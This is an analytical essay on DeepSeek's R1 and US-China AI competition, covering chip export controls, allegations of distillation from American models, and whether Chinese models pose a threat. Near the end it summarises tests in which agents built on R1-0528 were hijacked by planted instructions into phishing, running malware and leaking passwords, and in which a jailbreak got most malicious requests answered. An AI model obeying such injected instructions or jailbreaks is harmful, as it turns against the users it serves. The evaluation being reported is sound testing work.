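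China could also make the chips itself. Amodei and Pottinger had dismissed this, saying they knew of no notable cluster of Huawei's Ascend AI chips outside China. Allen was less sure. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had bought American equipment from other Chinese plants that had told the sellers they would use it for older chips. It expected to be processing 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometre lines by the end of 2025. If SMIC used them all for Huawei's Ascend 910C, it could make millions a year. Allen didn't expect that, because Huawei also needs the capacity for phones and laptops and SMIC has other customers. Huawei's chips were also improving slowly. According to RAND, its 2022 model was only 1.2 times better than the one before, while the leading companies were tripling performance with each generation.

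A Chinese AI engineer wrote a reply to Amodei that circulated widely in China and is translated in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. He agrees with Amodei that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached R1's level in 2024 or 2025. He also accepts that the export controls make powerful chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs. But he thinks they cannot seal China off for long, because AI spreads through markets and supply chains, as energy and semiconductors do, and no single country can withhold it the way it could a nuclear weapon.

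Despite the tone of their exchange, Amodei and the engineer both expect the controls to slow China down, and both expect China to have good chips eventually. They disagree about whether a lead of a few years can become permanent. That depends on how quickly AI systems can improve their successors, and a model trained on 2,048 chips provides almost no evidence about this.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that he, like Aschenbrenner, hoped a two-year lead would leave six months for safety work. Chinese models have mostly been less than a year behind since R1, so whatever else the controls had done by 2026, they had not produced a two-year lead.

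### If Washington had banned the H800 in 2022

Defenders of the controls have one good excuse for R1, which is that Washington wrote the first rules badly. According to Allen, officials knew that Nvidia might design a chip for China that met only one of the two thresholds, but assumed that this would take the usual several years. Nvidia instead had a legal product almost at once, because it modified finished A100s. It builds these chips with spare circuits and fuses so that it can work around defects, and it blew some of the fuses to slow the chips' links.

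RAND argues that if the Commerce Department had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which would have been much harder. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20 could not have been used for V3 at all. If he is right, R1 does not refute the claim that export controls can block such models, because a well-written rule in October 2022 would have stopped V3.

A rough calculation suggests otherwise. The H800 nearly matches the H100 in calculating speed, so H20s would have needed about 6.7 times V3's 2.788 million chip hours, or 18.7 million. DeepSeek's parent also had 10,000 A100s, bought before there were any controls. Each can do at most 312 trillion calculations a second in the usual 16-bit format. At 30% of that speed, V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations would have taken them:

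3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.3 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or 41 days

| Chips | Time for V3's final run |
|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s (what DeepSeek used) | 57 days |
| 2,048 H20s | 380 days |
| 30,000 H20s (the reported stock) | 26 days |
| 10,000 A100s | 41 days |

These times are underestimates for the larger clusters, because more time is lost to coordination between chips as their number grows. The A100 also cannot use the 8-bit format that DeepSeek relied on, and High-Flyer wanted some of its A100s for trading. But even at a third of the assumed speed, the A100s would have finished in about four months, so DeepSeek could probably have trained V3 without any chip that Nvidia made for China.

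DeepSeek would have had more trouble with the research before the final run. If that run was, to take an invented figure, a fifth of all the computing that went into V3, the A100s would have needed about seven months for all of it and could have run nothing else in that time. Engineers would often have had to wait to test new ideas. V3 would have arrived later and might have been worse. R1 would have been delayed too, although its own training took little computing.

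An earlier ban on the H800 would have slowed DeepSeek but probably not stopped it. To keep DeepSeek from building a near-frontier model, Washington would have had to ban the A100 before Liang bought his in 2021, when hardly anyone in government was thinking about language models. Closing loopholes faster is good policy for someone who wants to slow China down, but it doesn't support the claim that export controls could block China from building such models.

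### Huawei's chips and Washington's reversals

The slowing and capping claims would both be much weaker if Chinese companies could easily switch to Chinese chips, but by all accounts switching has been hard. In April 2025 Allen testified that Huawei's chips stood idle much of the time for lack of good software, and that moving all of DeepSeek's work onto them would probably take years. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

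By 2026, Liang was slightly more hopeful. He met investors on 20 May, and the minutes leaked two months later, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes him as cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips, the subject investors asked about most. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, which Liang said he was buying mainly to support Chinese hardware. He said bigger companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

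This statement to investors suggests that chips were still getting past the controls three and a half years after they began, and that a Chinese company with a choice still preferred Nvidia. It doesn't show that anyone was smuggling millions of chips, and 16,000 Huawei chips is far below Amodei's threshold.

American policy meanwhile tightened and then loosened. RAND and Amodei had urged Washington to ban the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it, which halted sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so Trump was allowing China to buy the kind of chip that Biden's officials had banned in 2022.

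The reversals make the capping claim harder to test. Amodei's forecast depended on the United States enforcing its controls well, so he can't be held to it if Washington allows the chips' sale to China. If a Chinese company built a far stronger system in 2027 using a large number of H200s, that would show how much such chips help, which would somewhat support Amodei. But we would learn little about whether strict controls could have held.

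### Running a model for the world

The claim that the controls slow Chinese companies also covers how widely they can run their trained models. Moonshot seemed to reach this limit with Kimi K3 in July 2026, when it paused new subscriptions after 48 hours of heavy demand and wrote on X, "Our GPUs are feeling it." *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, and that Chinese laboratories in general were still short of computing power under the American controls.

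The pause alone is weak evidence. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), agreed that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, but thought the main cause was its failure to foresee how popular K3 would be. He said new models often strain their makers' computers. K3 is also unusually large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3. A company with free access to Nvidia's best chips might also have run short of capacity, but it would probably have found more faster, and it could have rented it from almost anyone.

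Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July. Once the weights are public, a cloud company in Virginia or Frankfurt can run K3 on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy. By keeping chips scarce in China, the controls may reduce Moonshot's revenue, and so the money for its next model, without doing much to limit the use of K3.

The most recent reporting is a little more favourable to the controls. In November 2026 Ahmed warned that Chinese models may fall behind, and blamed the controls, the crackdown on distillation, and immature Chinese chips and software. Chinese chips are immature partly because of the controls, which also cover chipmaking machines. The crackdown on distillation is a separate policy, so if the gap did widen, it would be unclear how much each policy had contributed.

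### Blocking, slowing and capping after R1

R1 refuted the claim that export controls would block China from building near-frontier models, because DeepSeek built one on chips it could buy legally. Brookings was right that the policy had failed by the standard Raimondo set in 2023, although she had abandoned that standard a month before R1.

R1 provides little evidence about whether the controls slowed China. A talented company with several thousand good chips could have produced such a model in January 2025 whether the controls had delayed it by a year or not at all. Liang's complaint, the weak H20s that made up most of DeepSeek's newer stock, and the trouble with Huawei's chips are better evidence. Together they make it likely that the controls delayed Chinese companies somewhat. Nobody has a good estimate of how much, and there is even less evidence for the stronger view that the controls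 sped China up.

The capping claim was untested in January 2025 and remains so. V3 and R1 needed a few thousand chips, and the claim is about millions. K3 casts more doubt on it than R1 did, because K3 came close to the best American models in the first of the two years Amodei thought would be decisive, even though its developer ran short of chips within days of the launch. If Chinese models stay that close as American clusters grow, the number of chips will matter less than he thought. He predicted in his essay that the gap between American and Chinese clusters would "grow greatly" with the next generation of chips. Even if it has, the American lead in ability has not yet grown with it.

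## The allegation that DeepSeek copied American models

Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that China would stay competitive partly by taking American work. Nine days after R1 came out, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. By September 2026 three American security agencies were stating this as fact and accusing five more Chinese companies. How far R1 supports his prediction depends on whether DeepSeek took anything and, if so, what it took and how much that contributed to R1's ability.

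### Four ways to learn from a rival

| Method | What it provides | Place in the 2024 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The model itself, ready to run | Altman and Aschenbrenner both wanted weights protected |
| Stealing research secrets | Training methods, which the thief must still put to work | Aschenbrenner's main fear |
| Distillation | A model's answers, for use as training material | Not a danger that either of them stressed |
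| Reading published work | Ideas that the developer chose to reveal | Aschenbrenner expected little from it, because the leading labs had stopped publishing |

The accusations against DeepSeek are about distillation. If DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's weights, OpenAI could probably tell by comparing them with R1's published weights.

Theft of research secrets does happen. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood (2026) describes the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI technology in 2022 and 2023. The theft closely resembles what Aschenbrenner warned about, but Mahmood does not connect Ding with DeepSeek.

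Distillation is harder to classify, because the company doing it is often a customer receiving the same answers as any other. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract, and one who opens accounts under false names may be committing fraud. But distillation is not itself illegal, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and American laboratories routinely distil their own models. Vetting employees, as Aschenbrenner recommended, would not stop it.

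DeepSeek also had useful public information from OpenAI. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. OpenAI kept the details secret, but knowing that a method works helps a rival decide how to use its chips.

### What OpenAI and Sacks said in January 2025

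OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorization. Bloomberg reported at the time that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in the autumn of 2024. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models", according to a later Taipei Times article.

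These statements do concern R1, and the dates fit, since DeepSeek was developing its reasoning models that autumn. But neither OpenAI nor Sacks published account records, a count of requests or any matching text. Heavy use of the interface also has innocent explanations, such as testing, since DeepSeek's papers compare its models with OpenAI's on thousands of questions.

The House committee concluded in April 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, quotes that finding and adds that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That behavior is weak evidence of distillation, because a model might pick it up either from training on answers its developers collected from OpenAI or from the many ChatGPT conversations people had pasted onto the web.

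Mahmood also writes that DeepSeek's researchers "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples", citing the R1 paper. The paper does describe a few thousand worked solutions, but it says they came from DeepSeek's own model, R1-Zero. The first version, from January 2025, was vaguer. It listed several ways of collecting the examples, including prompting models it did not name. A suspicious reader could reasonably have wondered which models those were, but the paper does not support Mahmood's claim.

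### The accusations of February and April 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. These allegations are more specific than anything from January 2025, but they are OpenAI's description of records that outsiders have not seen. The memo is mainly about the training of R1's successor. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, also mentions some developers' claims that DeepSeek used Google's Gemini for the updated R1 of mid-2025, not the original model.

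Eleven days later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running "industrial-scale campaigns" against its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of tools |
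| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |

Headlines usually gave the total for all the companies, of which DeepSeek's share was about 1%. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It published one prompt that approximated those it had seen, but not the underlying records.

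Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which would produce worked examples for training. It says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. In R1's published recipe, V3 did a comparable job, judging which of two replies was more helpful.

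Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's exchanges or connect them with R1. It did argue that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Its figures show that the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much those answers improved any model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers.

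In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with prompts designed to get around American models' protections. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the accusation at length. Kratsios named no company, as Even Keel News (2026) noted, and published no evidence. He also conceded that distilled models do not reproduce all the originals' abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

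A congressional report from the week before did contain some evidence that outsiders could check. Investigators found that people had made about 11,000 modified copies of two public programs that relay requests to American models. They also found Chinese online shops openly selling access to Claude, whose top listings showed 50,000 transactions. People in China could easily get around the restrictions, but most of this evidence concerned access after R1, when American companies had tightened their rules.

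Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, whose author wants sanctions on the Chinese laboratories, concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any one of them. It adds that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the companies that said they were targets.

### The September 2026 advisory

The most direct official accusation about R1 came 20 months after its release, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since at least late 2024 and had used the results to train R1 and V3. They also named Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, described distillation as the "critical core" of the six companies' development work, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about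 it.

The agencies published no records to support the allegation, and its details fit R1 poorly. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of these came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled it by the middle of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept using both names. If so, most of the 12 are irrelevant to the model that alarmed people in January 2025.

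The important models on the list that existed in time for R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model. The list omits o1, the model that R1 nearly matched. The specific skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted include legal work, creative writing, question answering and the use of software tools, but not mathematics, where R1 was strongest. The agencies do say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, and they list mathematics among the skills Moonshot took. They may also have much better evidence that is classified. But the advisory's public details are stronger evidence that DeepSeek used American models to improve its products than that it copied o1.

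The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a billion tokens of answers would have cost only about $10,000 at list prices. A company that distils saves far more by avoiding the research that made the teacher model good. It is therefore fair to object to treating $5.6 million as the cost of inventing such a model, but DeepSeek had presented it only as the cost of a training run.

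### DeepSeek's denial

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper says that DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It adds that DeepSeek did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the last phase of pretraining.

DeepSeek told the scientists who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature* that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to *Scientific American*. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found this denial as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, reviewed the paper. He could not be certain that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other groups' replications showed that its method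 probably worked without them.

The denial covers only pretraining and reasoning examples. DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 200,000 general examples, many of them reused from V3. If DeepSeek did train on answers from GPT-4o, these examples are a likely place for them. DeepSeek has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can check.

R1 could also have depended on OpenAI in a subtler way. If V3-Base's training data included a great deal of o1's output from the web, reinforcement learning might only have brought out behavior the model had already learned. DeepSeek tested this on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions and 9.3% for GPT-4o. On AIME 2025, which was written after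 Alibaba trained the model, it scored 18.1%, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's tuned version.

This is good evidence that the method does not need examples from o1. It does not prove that V3 learned nothing from American models, since Qwen2-Math could have learned from GPT-4's answers, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's 77.9%. But V3's size can easily explain much of that difference, because it has almost a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen2-Math.

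### Beijing's defence

Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation instead of denying that it happens. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. Their Chinese counterparts replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to a US official quoted by Reuters in November.

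In public, the Chinese commerce ministry has been more combative. It called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers use worldwide, the state-owned Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In July it had also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

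The American complaint is about false accounts and breaches of terms of service, so the ministry's point that distillation is common is correct but doesn't answer it. The comparison with American companies is also weaker than it looks for R1, because DeepSeek's licence explicitly permits people to distil it.

### What a student model can learn

DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation can be powerful. The table gives percentage scores in contest mathematics (AIME 2024), science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). Both 32-billion-parameter models started from the same Alibaba model.

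| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| The same starting model, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Training the 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs worked much better than using reinforcement learning on it directly, and took far less computing power. But the models trained on R1's outputs did not perform as well as R1 itself. The smallest easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but fell well behind it in science and programming. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

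These students were also trained on every step of R1's reasoning. DeepSeek lacked this advantage with o1, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and showed users only a summary and the final answer. A summary may leave out the false starts and corrections that make a long chain of reasoning useful for training. Asking a model to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, only partly solves this problem, because the model produces a plausible explanation that may differ from how it found the answer.

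o1's final answers were still useful for training other models. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to train an Alibaba model. So Chinese researchers were openly distilling o1 two months before R1's release, and DeepSeek could have done the same. The Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

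The amount of text involved also limits what distillation can explain. R1's 800,000 or so fine-tuning examples averaged 5,355 tokens each. If all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude had produced answers of that length, they would have supplied:

150,000 × 5,355 ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

That is nearly a fifth as much text as R1's fine-tuning set, enough to change how a model behaves. But DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 18,000 times as many. Distillation on this scale could help finish a model, but DeepSeek still had to build the base model and buy or rent the chips to train it.

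Copied behaviour is also likely to break down on long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of making at least one error in 100 steps is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Over ten steps the chance is only about 10%. A student model trained on a teacher's successful attempts has seldom seen the situations its own mistakes create, so it may be unable to recover from them. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and can learn which corrections succeed. A student can also learn some of this from examples in which the teacher corrects a mistake. R1's distilled models learned from such examples, but OpenAI withheld examples of this kind.

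Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones in contest mathematics than in long software tasks. Reliance on copying would likely produce this pattern, but a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning would have much the same effect, so the pattern does not establish the cause.

### Copying and independent strength

The more R1 owed to distillation, the better it fits the warning that China would catch up by taking American work, and the less it fits a warning about independent Chinese strength. A company that depends on copying can follow closely and undercut its rival's prices, but copying alone cannot put it ahead, because someone else has to build the better model first. If R1 was mostly DeepSeek's own work, it is better evidence that a Chinese laboratory could one day move ahead, and it counts against Aschenbrenner's view that China would stay stuck unless American secrets leaked.

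On the public evidence, R1's ability to reason came mainly from DeepSeek's own training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards based on checkable answers, OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that DeepSeek would most have wanted to copy, and other groups got similar methods to work. DeepSeek may well have used American models' answers to train R1's general skills, and V3's training data certainly included some from the web. Those answers would have been a real help, but would explain little of the mathematical performance that made R1 famous.

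Even if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, that would only partly vindicate Aschenbrenner. He was right that China would try to benefit from American work, but his main remedy was to stop secrets leaking from the laboratories, whereas distillation uses answers that the laboratories sell.

Mahmood argues that distillation may explain why the best Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones, by about seven months on average since 2023. He thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But companies that read the same papers, see which products succeed and have fewer chips could also follow at a fairly steady distance. Mahmood himself says it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI, and Taboga still called its effectiveness and cost unresolved in October 2026. The US official quoted by Reuters said Washington considers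 industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The case for copying is stronger for some later models than for R1. The three agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used that data only in the last weeks of training. If the agencies are right, how close K3 came to Fable 5 that July is weaker evidence of what Moonshot could have done alone.

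## Whether a capable Chinese model is a threat

By January 2025 DeepSeek had a model nearly as good as OpenAI's o1, whatever it had taken from American models. Many people in Washington concluded directly from this that the United States was in danger, but that conclusion requires at least four further premises.

| Premise | What it requires | What R1's release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chinese companies can build models good enough to matter for espionage, cyberattack or war | Direct evidence, mostly about mathematics and programming |
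| State control | Beijing can direct those companies or use their models as it likes | Almost nothing |
| Intention | Beijing wants to use the models against the United States or its allies | Nothing |
| Harm | The attempt would get past American defences and do damage that China could not do anyway | Nothing |

Even on capability, R1 was weak at some of the skills that would matter most, as its low score on CAISI's security challenges showed.

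R1 can still raise estimates of how likely the danger is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in December 2024 someone gave the capability premise a 50% chance of being true, and the other three premises a 60% chance of all being true if it was. She would put the danger at 30%. If R1 raises her first figure to 95%, her estimate of the danger rises to 57%. A sceptic who agreed with her about capability but gave the other three premises only a 5% chance would move from 2.5% to just under 5%. Both estimates nearly double, but the two people disagree about China's government, and R1 gives neither of them a reason to change their mind about that.

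Defence planners often reply that they must judge by capability, because a government can change its intentions far faster than it can build an arsenal. Aschenbrenner's argument about a decisive lead relies on similar reasoning. This is a good reason for caution, but the threat claim can't depend on capability alone, because hardly anyone in Washington would have called R1 a threat to national security if a French company had released it.

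A capable Chinese model can be dangerous even if Beijing has no hostile plan. Criminals anywhere can misuse a model whose weights are freely available, and businesses can install a model that attackers can easily hijack.

### Altman's "close hold"

Altman predicted in July 2024 that authoritarian regimes would closely guard AI's benefits. Six months later, DeepSeek published R1's weights, while OpenAI kept o1's private. On a plain reading, the release counts against Altman's prediction. It was much more likely under the rival view that Chinese developers share their models when sharing suits them.

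Altman's best defence is that he wrote about regimes and DeepSeek is a company. Nothing public suggests that Beijing ordered R1's free release, so the release is little evidence of what Beijing would do with a powerful AI of its own. That is fair, but anyone who uses this defence also can't treat DeepSeek's technical success as a sign that the Chinese state is winning a race.

Openness can also serve a state's aims. Free models win users abroad, take business from American companies that charge for theirs, and get foreign developers used to building on Chinese work. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Altman had wanted the American side to use open models to spread its values. By October 2026 the state-owned Global Times was presenting openness as a national answer to American restrictions. Its editorial *Washington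 issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) calls DeepSeek's open-source strategy "the most powerful response to technological blockades".

This may well be a better warning than Altman's, but he expected authoritarian governments to withhold AI, not give it away. R1's release doesn't support a claim broad enough to cover both, because that claim would also have fit if China had withheld the model.

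Beijing has since moved some way towards what Altman described. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had spent the past month discussing possible limits with leading technology companies, and that these could cover unreleased models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data. It would do the same for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems.

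The draft has large exemptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain. The ministry also promised simplified licensing for open-source exports. These rules would not have stopped anyone from using R1 after its release. But even simplified licensing would let officials refuse a licence before a model is released. If they do so for China's best model, Altman's prediction will look much better than it did in January 2025.

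Altman also predicted that if authoritarian states took the lead in AI, they would force foreign companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons. They have not taken the lead, so neither R1 nor anything since has tested those predictions.

### Beijing's part in DeepSeek

The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project implied that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence, or soon would be. China does have national plans for AI. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes a 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and a new five-year plan that calls for "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant. The newer plan also aims to put AI to use across strategic sectors. Spreading AI through an economy is different from racing to superintelligence, although a government could do both.

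A government running a crash programme would presumably support its best laboratory. The commission wanted Washington to give AI companies priority access to supplies, but there is no sign that Beijing did anything similar for DeepSeek before R1. High-Flyer funded the work, and Liang complained publicly that he could not get enough chips.

Senior officials noticed DeepSeek early. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang took comments on a draft government report. On 17 February he was among the entrepreneurs who met Xi Jinping. The first invitation presumably went out before R1's release, perhaps because of V3. The meetings show that officials were interested in the company, but they are poor evidence that officials chose its goals.

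State money came later. According to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, Liang himself put up a controlling share of the first outside round in June 2026, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the top backers. State investors supplied only 2% of that round but 27% of the second one in October, according to figures from The Information relayed in Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). China's national AI fund put in 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) each time, which accounts for nearly all the state money in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom and several large financial institutions joined the second with 2 to 8 billion yuan each. The state's share of that round comes to:

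0.27 × 105.5 billion yuan ≈ 28.5 billion yuan, or about $4.3 billion

This change brings DeepSeek closer to the commission's picture of "ostensibly private" companies, but R1 may have caused it. State investors bought in after R1 had made the company famous, so their investment is weak evidence of a plan that existed before January 2025. Liang also remains in charge. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that he repeatedly told investors in May that he was committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of China's leading laboratories is therefore trying to build AGI, as OpenAI is, but Liang's ambition does not show that the government has a programme to build it.

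China's total spending on AI is hard to estimate because ministries, provinces, state banks and private companies all pay for parts of it. In the week of R1's release, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years, which is good evidence of state support. But in the same week, a group of private companies announced plans to spend $500 billion over four years on the Stargate data-centre project in the United States, so the size of the spending alone isn't enough to tell a state race from an investment boom.

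Lin argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. In 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% price cut for V4 Pro permanent. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than 30 provincial governments back their own favourites, often against Beijing's priorities. Chinese commentators call this kind of competition *neijuan*, or "involution", because competitors work harder without earning more.

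This account fits R1 better than a state race does. A government that had organised its laboratories for a sprint to superintelligence would hardly want them to destroy one another's profits. Lin's evidence counts against a single directed programme, but China could still be a formidable rival without one. Provincial money is still state money, Lin accepts that Beijing has the legal power to make companies obey it, and harsh competition may produce stronger companies than central planning would.

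### Data, propaganda and hijacked agents

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, published by the House Select Committee on China in April 2025, calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". Besides its findings on distillation and restricted Nvidia chips, the committee concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government classes as a Chinese military company. It also found that the model covertly slants its answers towards Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

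Some of the committee's supporting evidence is thin. The committee opens with an unnamed American AI executive who thought the American lead was "closer to three months" than to 18. Anthropic's Clark estimated six. It also cites a finding by Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, that accounts linked to China celebrated R1 on social media. Governments routinely promote their countries' successes, so this is weak evidence of danger.

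The finding about data is more substantial, but it concerns DeepSeek's app. Someone who downloads R1's weights and runs them on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. The app's users face a real risk because Chinese law gives the government wide powers to demand data from companies. R1's quality adds to this risk only by attracting users, since a mediocre chatbot with as many users would expose as much data.

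CAISI's 2025 evaluation provides better evidence because it measured behaviour. Alongside the capability tests, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in three other ways:

- **Hijacking.** Testers gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and exposed them to malicious instructions designed to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.
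- **Jailbreaking.** When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Political bias.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The hijacking result is a good reason for a business to be cautious about giving a DeepSeek agent access to its email. But it shows that the product is badly secured, which carelessness or lack of money would explain as well as malice would. The jailbreaking result matters less than it seems for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The political bias is the best evidence of state control, because it suggests that Chinese law affects what a private company's model will write. But deciding how a chatbot answers questions about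 Taiwan requires far less control over DeepSeek than deciding what the company builds.

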